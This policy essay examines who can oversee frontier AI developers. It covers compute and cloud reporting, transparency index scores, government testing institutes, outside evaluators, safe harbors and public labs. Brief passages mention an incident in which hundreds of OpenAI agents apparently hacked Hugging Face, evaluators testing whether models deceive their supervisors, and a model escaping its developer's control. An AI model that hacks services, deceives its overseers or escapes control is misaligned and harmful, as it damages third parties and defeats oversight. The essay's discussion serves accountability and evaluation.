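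Cloud companies also have a limited view of their customers' work. They know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but not necessarily whether the customer is running a recommendation system, a weather simulation or a language model, and customers would object if the company read their data. At the end of 2025, at least half of the world's AI computing power was used for something other than the frontier labs' work, so a large cluster is not by itself a sign of a new frontier model. Some data center owners would also be reporting on themselves, since Google, Meta and SpaceX train their own models in their own data centers. Amazon does not own a frontier lab, but it would have to report on Anthropic, a customer that owes it at least $110 billion and in which it holds shares.

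*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right points in the supply chain, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its parameters. Hardware rules can slow the next model and help a regulator identify which companies are training at the largest scale. But a regulator can learn very little from them about whether a given model is dangerous, and has to get that information from the developer.

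### Uses, and a society that can take a knock

People who think capable models will spread whatever governments do will want to protect the things those models could be used to attack or damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want defenses that go beyond training models to behave well and keeping them out of the wrong hands. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defenses. They also criticize people who treat today's institutions as fixed. For example, they want faster and better drug testing instead of an argument about whether AI or the regulator is the obstacle.

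*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the reasoning behind this. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference lies in what the person does with the email. Email filters and banks are better placed to stop the fraud, and their defenses work equally well whether the text came from Claude, Kimi or a human. Rules on uses, such as the laws on lending or medical devices, also apply whichever model is used. They cover a start-up that adapts a Chinese model to screen job applicants, while none of the rules in the table do.

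The strongest evidence for this view is how closely other developers have followed the leading labs. Open-weight models are only months behind, so within about a year almost any ability that worries a regulator in a closed model will be in one that anyone can download. Rules for the leading labs can delay this a little or make the labs more careful in the meantime, but they can't prevent it.

The concentration of AI development does not make uses easier to oversee, however. AI has hundreds of millions of users, and hospitals, banks and water companies each have their own regulators and budgets. Building resilience to AI's risks also takes years. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is quickly becoming part of the core functioning of America's critical infrastructure and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. It is also unclear what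 resilience would mean in the worst cases. A society can absorb a wave of fraud, but it might not recover from an engineered disease, and better email filters would not help against a model that escaped its developer's control.

Defenders also need to know what to defend against, and the frontier labs find out first. For example, the strongest closed models could exploit browser flaws that Kimi K3 could not, so the browser's maintainers could use those results to repair the flaws before a downloadable model could exploit them. If the followers' lag in hacking is four to seven months, defenders have roughly that long to make repairs. Rules that require developers to test their models and share the results are therefore one of the cheaper ways to improve resilience, and the two camps have less to disagree about than their essays suggest.

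### Whether such rules protect the leaders

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Sacks wrote that audits and assessments are fixed costs that big labs with a single family of models can afford but makers of many small custom models cannot. Opponents have raised the same objection to nearly every proposal for frontier rules, and it deserves a serious answer because the industry has few competitors.

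Sacks's objection is weak when applied to SB 53. The full duties apply only to a company that has more than $500 million of revenue and has done a run costing something like $100 million. Even Inflection AI would have owed only the light duties, since it had very little revenue. Compliance would also cost little compared with computing. A lab that employed 50 people at $500,000 each to deal with regulators would spend $25 million a year, or 2.5% to 5% of the cost of one run the size of Grok 4. Computing costs were the main obstacle for the start-ups that dropped out, and a law that exempts small developers doesn't add to them. VandeHei and Allen instead reply to Sacks that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that users can download and alter. But extending the rules to small models would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

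The objection is more convincing against rules that give officials or competitors a lot of discretion. Under a secret framework, a company with lawyers in Washington and a chief executive who meets the president can find out what the government wants, but a newcomer can't. A power to block training runs could keep out a newcomer like xAI, which had a frontier model about two years after its founding. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doesn't mind regulation but objects to Amodei designing it, since Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine. Hashim similarly worried that Anthropic's draft bill could close off stronger regulation later.

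One reply is to design the regulator so that no company can dominate it. An article in Lawfare examines a model that the executive branch is now considering for AI, the self-regulatory organization, a private body whose rules bind its members by law. A government agency would supervise it, and members could appeal its decisions to the agency and then to federal court. The article argues that capture threatens every kind of regulator and that this structure has unusual ways to check it. The usual American model is FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers and has more than 3,000 member firms. A body for frontier AI would have five or perhaps ten members, and two or three of them would employ most of the experts. This is the proposal's weakest point, so the supervising agency would need experts of its own.

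Amodei's speed limit would hold back the leaders and might help others catch up. The longest wait he proposes, 90 days, is about as long as the best open-weight model's recent lag on a public index. The two aren't directly comparable, because the wait would apply to using a model for research, not to selling it. But a rule that slowed American labs and left Moonshot alone would narrow their lead, which is the main reason Amodei links the plan to chip controls and talks with China. Such a rule would protect Anthropic from new American competitors but leave it more exposed to Chinese ones.

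### What would change the answer

The five frontier developers look like the best first target, based on evidence from 2026. Only they can test the strongest models before anyone else has them, and a regulator can reach all of them. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to identify them, as long as it isn't the only test of which models are dangerous. Chip and cloud records can show whether another developer has joined them. Defenses against misuse have to cover whatever developers behind the frontier release. These defenses take longest to build, so governments have good reason to start on them alongside developer oversight. How much effort each target deserves depends mainly on two quantities that may change.

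The best target depends partly on how far followers lag behind the leading labs, which is best tracked with private tests. If followers caught up within weeks, tests at the leading labs would give defenders almost no warning, and rules for those labs would mainly push customers to developers the rules don't cover. More effort would then have to go into resilience and overseeing uses, and into chip controls if they could lengthen the lag again. If the lag grew to two years, perhaps because chip controls and defenses against distillation worked, rules for five companies would cover most of the danger for most of that time.

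The other is the gap between the models labs use and the models they sell. If a lab keeps its best model for its own research, outsiders have no benchmark scores and no release to regulate, so the European duties and the American framework would cover less and less of what matters. Oversight would have to rely on rules about internal use, such as California's summaries or Amodei's wait. Cloud records might also become more useful, because a lab that used models heavily in its research would need many chips, and the data center's owner could at least report how many.

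Followers could easily get closer to the leading labs' public models while falling further behind their internal ones. Comparisons of released models would then show a shrinking lead, and governments might relax the rules for the leading labs just as those labs were becoming harder to catch.

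## Who outside the companies can check them

A second problem for oversight is finding out whether companies follow the rules a government chooses, and concentration makes this harder. Most of the people who know how to test a frontier model now work for the labs, which also control the chips and decide who may examine a model before its release. People who examine frontier models mostly have to ask for access, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records.

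### What the companies leave out

Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. Four models had open-source training code, and the other 11 had restrictive licenses or an unclear status. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had unreleased code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the parameter count, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models.

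Without the code and data, an outsider can use a closed model but can't repeat its training or work out which part of it caused a particular behavior. Outsiders can't fully check the published test scores either. A model trained on the test questions will score too high, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that no company it covered adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

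For some of the most urgent questions, such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, outsiders need the model itself, preferably with its safeguards off, more than they need its training code.

### What the transparency index scores

The index gives each company up to 100 points, one for each question about its main model that it answers adequately. In 2025, 34 questions covered what went into the model, such as data, computing power and cost. Another 30 covered the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 covered what happens after release, such as who uses it and how the company deals with misuse. Companies earn points for disclosure, not good conduct, so a company that openly described poor safety testing could outscore a careful one that published nothing.

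The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI concludes that companies grew less transparent. That is partly true, but the list of companies scored also changed.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
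| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | 14 |

The average for the nine companies that appear in both years fell from 55 to 49, which is only about a third of the drop in the overall average. Most of the rest comes from a change in which companies were included. The 2025 edition left out five developers that had averaged 63, among them Microsoft and Hugging Face, and added four that averaged 22.

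Wan and colleagues also rewrote the questions. They now check, for example, whether a company names the five largest sources of each kind of training data, so a company that published as much as before could lose points. The way they collected answers changed too. In 2024 every company sent in a report, and the average report contained new information on about 17 questions. In 2025 six companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, sent none, and the researchers searched for the answers themselves. That may explain part of Mistral's 37-point fall, although Anthropic lost only five points.

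Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025. Still, the evidence that disclosure is low is stronger than the evidence that it fell. Anthropic and OpenAI got no points on the nine questions about computing power or the five about the size and makeup of the training data, and Google got one point out of those 14. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly everything. But IBM sells to businesses that want such documents and isn't competing to build the strongest model, so it has less to lose by being open.

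Few outsiders have the skills to do this work. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's leading researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. His colleagues had already finalized the scores, and one of them separately reviewed his contributions.

### Government institutes

Stanford HAI lists five countries with fully working AI safety or security institutes: Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel. The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, have tested frontier models before release.

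CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026, when it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see whether a model is able to do dangerous tasks that the ordinary version would refuse.

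The agreements are voluntary, and nobody in the government or the labs has to act on what CAISI finds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department used export controls against it, and that the tests had little influence on the decision. Political control has also been a problem. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director to run CAISI temporarily (Bennet (2026), *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

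The ban on publishing was apparently not total. CAISI and AISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, and Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, cited it in an August letter to the Commerce Department. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, and an administration has more reason to publicize the weaknesses of foreign models than those of American ones.

Access will probably stay voluntary for now. When the White House announced an executive order and an industry accord on "super intelligence" in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

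AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but it has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, a little under $90 million compared with about $15 million this year. Transformer notes that the documents published with GPT-5.6 and with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This isn't conclusive, since CAISI's agreements also cover classified work and it may have reported its findings privately, but the funding gap makes it easy to believe that AISI found more.

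AISI's access also depends on the US government, which could probably shut out the British testers even if the lab wanted them, by using export controls as it did in June.

The European Commission is the main exception among public examiners because the AI Act lets it demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market and fine a company that refuses. It still needs staff who know how to use that access.

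### METR, Apollo Research and universities

METR, a nonprofit in California, measures what AI systems can do and how safe they are. Apollo Research, in London, specializes in testing whether models deceive the people who use or supervise them. Both need a lab's invitation to test a model before release. A lab that dislikes a result can leave the evaluator out next time or allow less time for the tests, without breaking a contract. Dropping a well-known evaluator would attract bad publicity, but that gives evaluators only limited protection.

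Evaluators need still more cooperation to investigate what happens inside a company. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Investigators need records and staff accounts from the organizations involved to reconstruct an event like that, because they can't do it by testing the public version of a model.

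University groups usually examine closed models as ordinary customers. The terms of service typically forbid attempts to get around the safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to do, and the company can close the account. Once a group has downloaded an open-weight model, however, it can study the parameters as closely as it likes, and nobody can withdraw the model. This gives academics a useful role, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. But findings about an open-weight model such as Kimi may not hold for Claude, whose developer trained it differently, and academics have no comparable access to the models that labs use internally.

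| Examiner | Who grants access to closed models | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The lab, by voluntary agreement | The lab or the US administration |
| AISI | The lab, by voluntary agreement | The lab, and probably the US government |
| European Commission | EU law, for models offered in Europe | EU legislators |
| METR and Apollo Research | The lab, by invitation | The lab |
| University groups | The lab, usually on the same terms as customers | The lab |

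### More chips or more access

Public computing is the most popular remedy, perhaps because it requires nothing of the companies. In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29–0 for a bill to put NAIRR, the shared national computing resource, into law. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" (Roll Call (2026), *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). In August the NSF started a $100 million program for regional computing hubs, beginning with ten (Bennet (2026), *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). If the ten hubs split the money equally, each could rent roughly 380 to 760 H100s for a year.

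That would help academics who study open-weight models or invent testing methods, but it would not give them access to closed models. Testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one, and the developer often runs the model on its own machines. Examiners of closed models are therefore more likely to lack permission than computing power.

Under structured access, a company gives approved researchers more than customers get, such as a version without safeguards or a view of the model's internal calculations, but keeps the parameters on its own servers. Labs reasonably worry about security, because each additional person with access to a model without safeguards could be the source of a leak. Critics worry more that a lab will choose friendly researchers. An independent panel could choose them instead, though the lab would still control the servers. Outsiders can't easily tell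 how much of this access exists. The transparency index has four questions about access, including whether the developer says how outside researchers can get special access or free use. On these questions, Anthropic, Google and Meta each got two points, and OpenAI and xAI got none.

Researchers who aren't on anyone's approved list need legal protection, often called a safe harbor. In its simplest form, the company promises not to sue or ban people who test a model in good faith and report what they find. A law guaranteeing the same protection would be better. But a researcher trying to get bomb-making instructions out of a model looks the same as a criminal doing so, at least until the researcher reports the flaw. Requiring researchers to register first would help distinguish them, but it would also restore some of the gatekeeping the protection is meant to remove. A safe harbor also can't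 help anyone test a model that isn't available to the public.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei's proposed federal law would put evaluators inside the labs, which has precedents in other industries. The American nuclear regulator stations its inspectors at every nuclear power plant and limits how long each can stay at one site, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

That risk would be worse in AI, where the evaluators' next employer might well be the lab they were inspecting. Banning them from joining a lab for a few years afterward would reduce the temptation, but it would also deter many of the best candidates. Confidentiality is the other weakness, because an evaluator who can report a serious problem only to the company gives the public little check on it. The evaluators would need to report to an agency that can publish their findings and act on them, though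 the June ban on CAISI's reports shows that a government can silence its own examiners too.

### Public pay

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work the administration's AI plan assigns it. The top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, or about $350,000 per person with other costs included. At that rate, CAISI's entire $15 million would employ about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. New PhDs can earn several times the federal maximum in corporate research jobs, so IFP wants CAISI to use special hiring rules to pay senior staff more than that maximum.

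The House bill to put CAISI into law, which the science committee passed unanimously, would authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. That is less than the $27 million the administration requested for 2027. Obernolte offered amendments to raise the amount to $100 million and remove a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, then withdrew both. CAISI has supporters in both parties, and Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the administration in June in support of CAISI's research. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger body with its own secure computers, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and then $67 million to $155 million a year.

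No government salary will match the labs' best offers, but pay may not be the main obstacle. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, is CAISI's head of AI safety. Burns also left Anthropic for a government post, which he held for only four days, and a higher salary would not have kept him there longer. An expert choosing between a lab and CAISI has to consider whether they would lose the CAISI job in the next political quarrel. A law establishing CAISI would protect the institution, but not necessarily its director.

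IFP also wants a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for some of NIST's work, including CAISI's. This could bring in money quickly, but it could also make CAISI partly dependent on the companies it examines, so the foundation would need strict limits on what industry money could fund.

### A jointly funded public lab

Several governments could instead fund a shared lab modeled on CERN, the particle physics center near Geneva that more than 20 countries fund. The closest existing example is LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, founded it to build AI that is safe by design. According to Bengio (2026), Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero in October 2026, and it plans to raise billions more.

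Critics reply that a public alternative may arrive too late to matter because frontier models improve so fast and cost so much to match. The figures support them if the aim is to compete. Two hundred million dollars is 20% to 40% of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final run alone, and about what Anthropic spent on computing every two days in the third quarter of 2026. An annual budget the size of CERN's, well over $1 billion, would have covered roughly two weeks of that spending. A public lab that reached the frontier would also be another competitor, and it would need outside examiners as much as Anthropic does.

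The case for such a lab is stronger if its purpose is to check other people's models. It could study open-weight models in depth, train mid-sized ones to learn how dangerous behavior arises, and employ people who understand large training runs but don't depend on a company. It wouldn't need to keep up with OpenAI to do this. It would still need the companies' permission, or a law, to examine closed models.

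### Whether to work inside or outside

All these remedies need people, and the people best able to do the work are mostly in the labs. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning about the risks AI companies were taking. Others had left labs with similar warnings, but this time important staff who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier and was about to join METR.

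The labs argue that safety researchers should stay because their work does the most good where the strongest models are. An insider can test a model months before anyone else and change how the company trains it. Anca Dragan gave much the same reason for leaving Berkeley for Google DeepMind. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that staff also stay because they expect less conscientious people to replace them if they leave.

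Bengio has urged people at the labs who put safety first to leave, though he accepts that insiders have far more information and resources. He argues that the labs' safety work is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He says each company believes it must win because only it would use the technology responsibly, and he rejects that belief. Bengio admits that he played down warnings about AI for years because he loved his work, and he suspects others of doing the same. His nonprofit is hiring, so he, like the labs, has an interest in where these people work.

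Frazier and his co-author, Bharat Chandar, chose to stay in universities for a different reason. They cite OpenAI's own figures, in which AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labor, using models months ahead of the public ones. They worry that such knowledge, and the power that comes with it, is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower". Their argument holds even if every lab is careful, because legislators and courts would still need advice from people the labs don't employ.

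A lab with thousands of staff can usually replace a safety researcher, while one more expert would be a noticeable addition to a body of CAISI's size. But the outside institutions couldn't hire many people at once. A hundred new experts at $350,000 each would cost $35 million a year, more than twice CAISI's present funding. Bengio's advice therefore suits a few people now, and would suit many only if governments or donors first provided the money.

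Outsiders' knowledge also goes out of date. A researcher who leaves a lab understands its current methods well, but probably not the ones it will use two years later, so outside examiners need to keep recruiting people who have recently left. These recruits would be even more useful if they could keep some access to the lab after leaving.

The labs' case is most convincing for someone with the authority to delay a release or change a training run, and few safety researchers have that authority. Benton doesn't expect political will to restrain AI to emerge while nobody outside the companies can see frontier development, and he wants to prove that independent checks are possible. To do that, METR will need the cooperation of the companies he is worried about, including the one he left.
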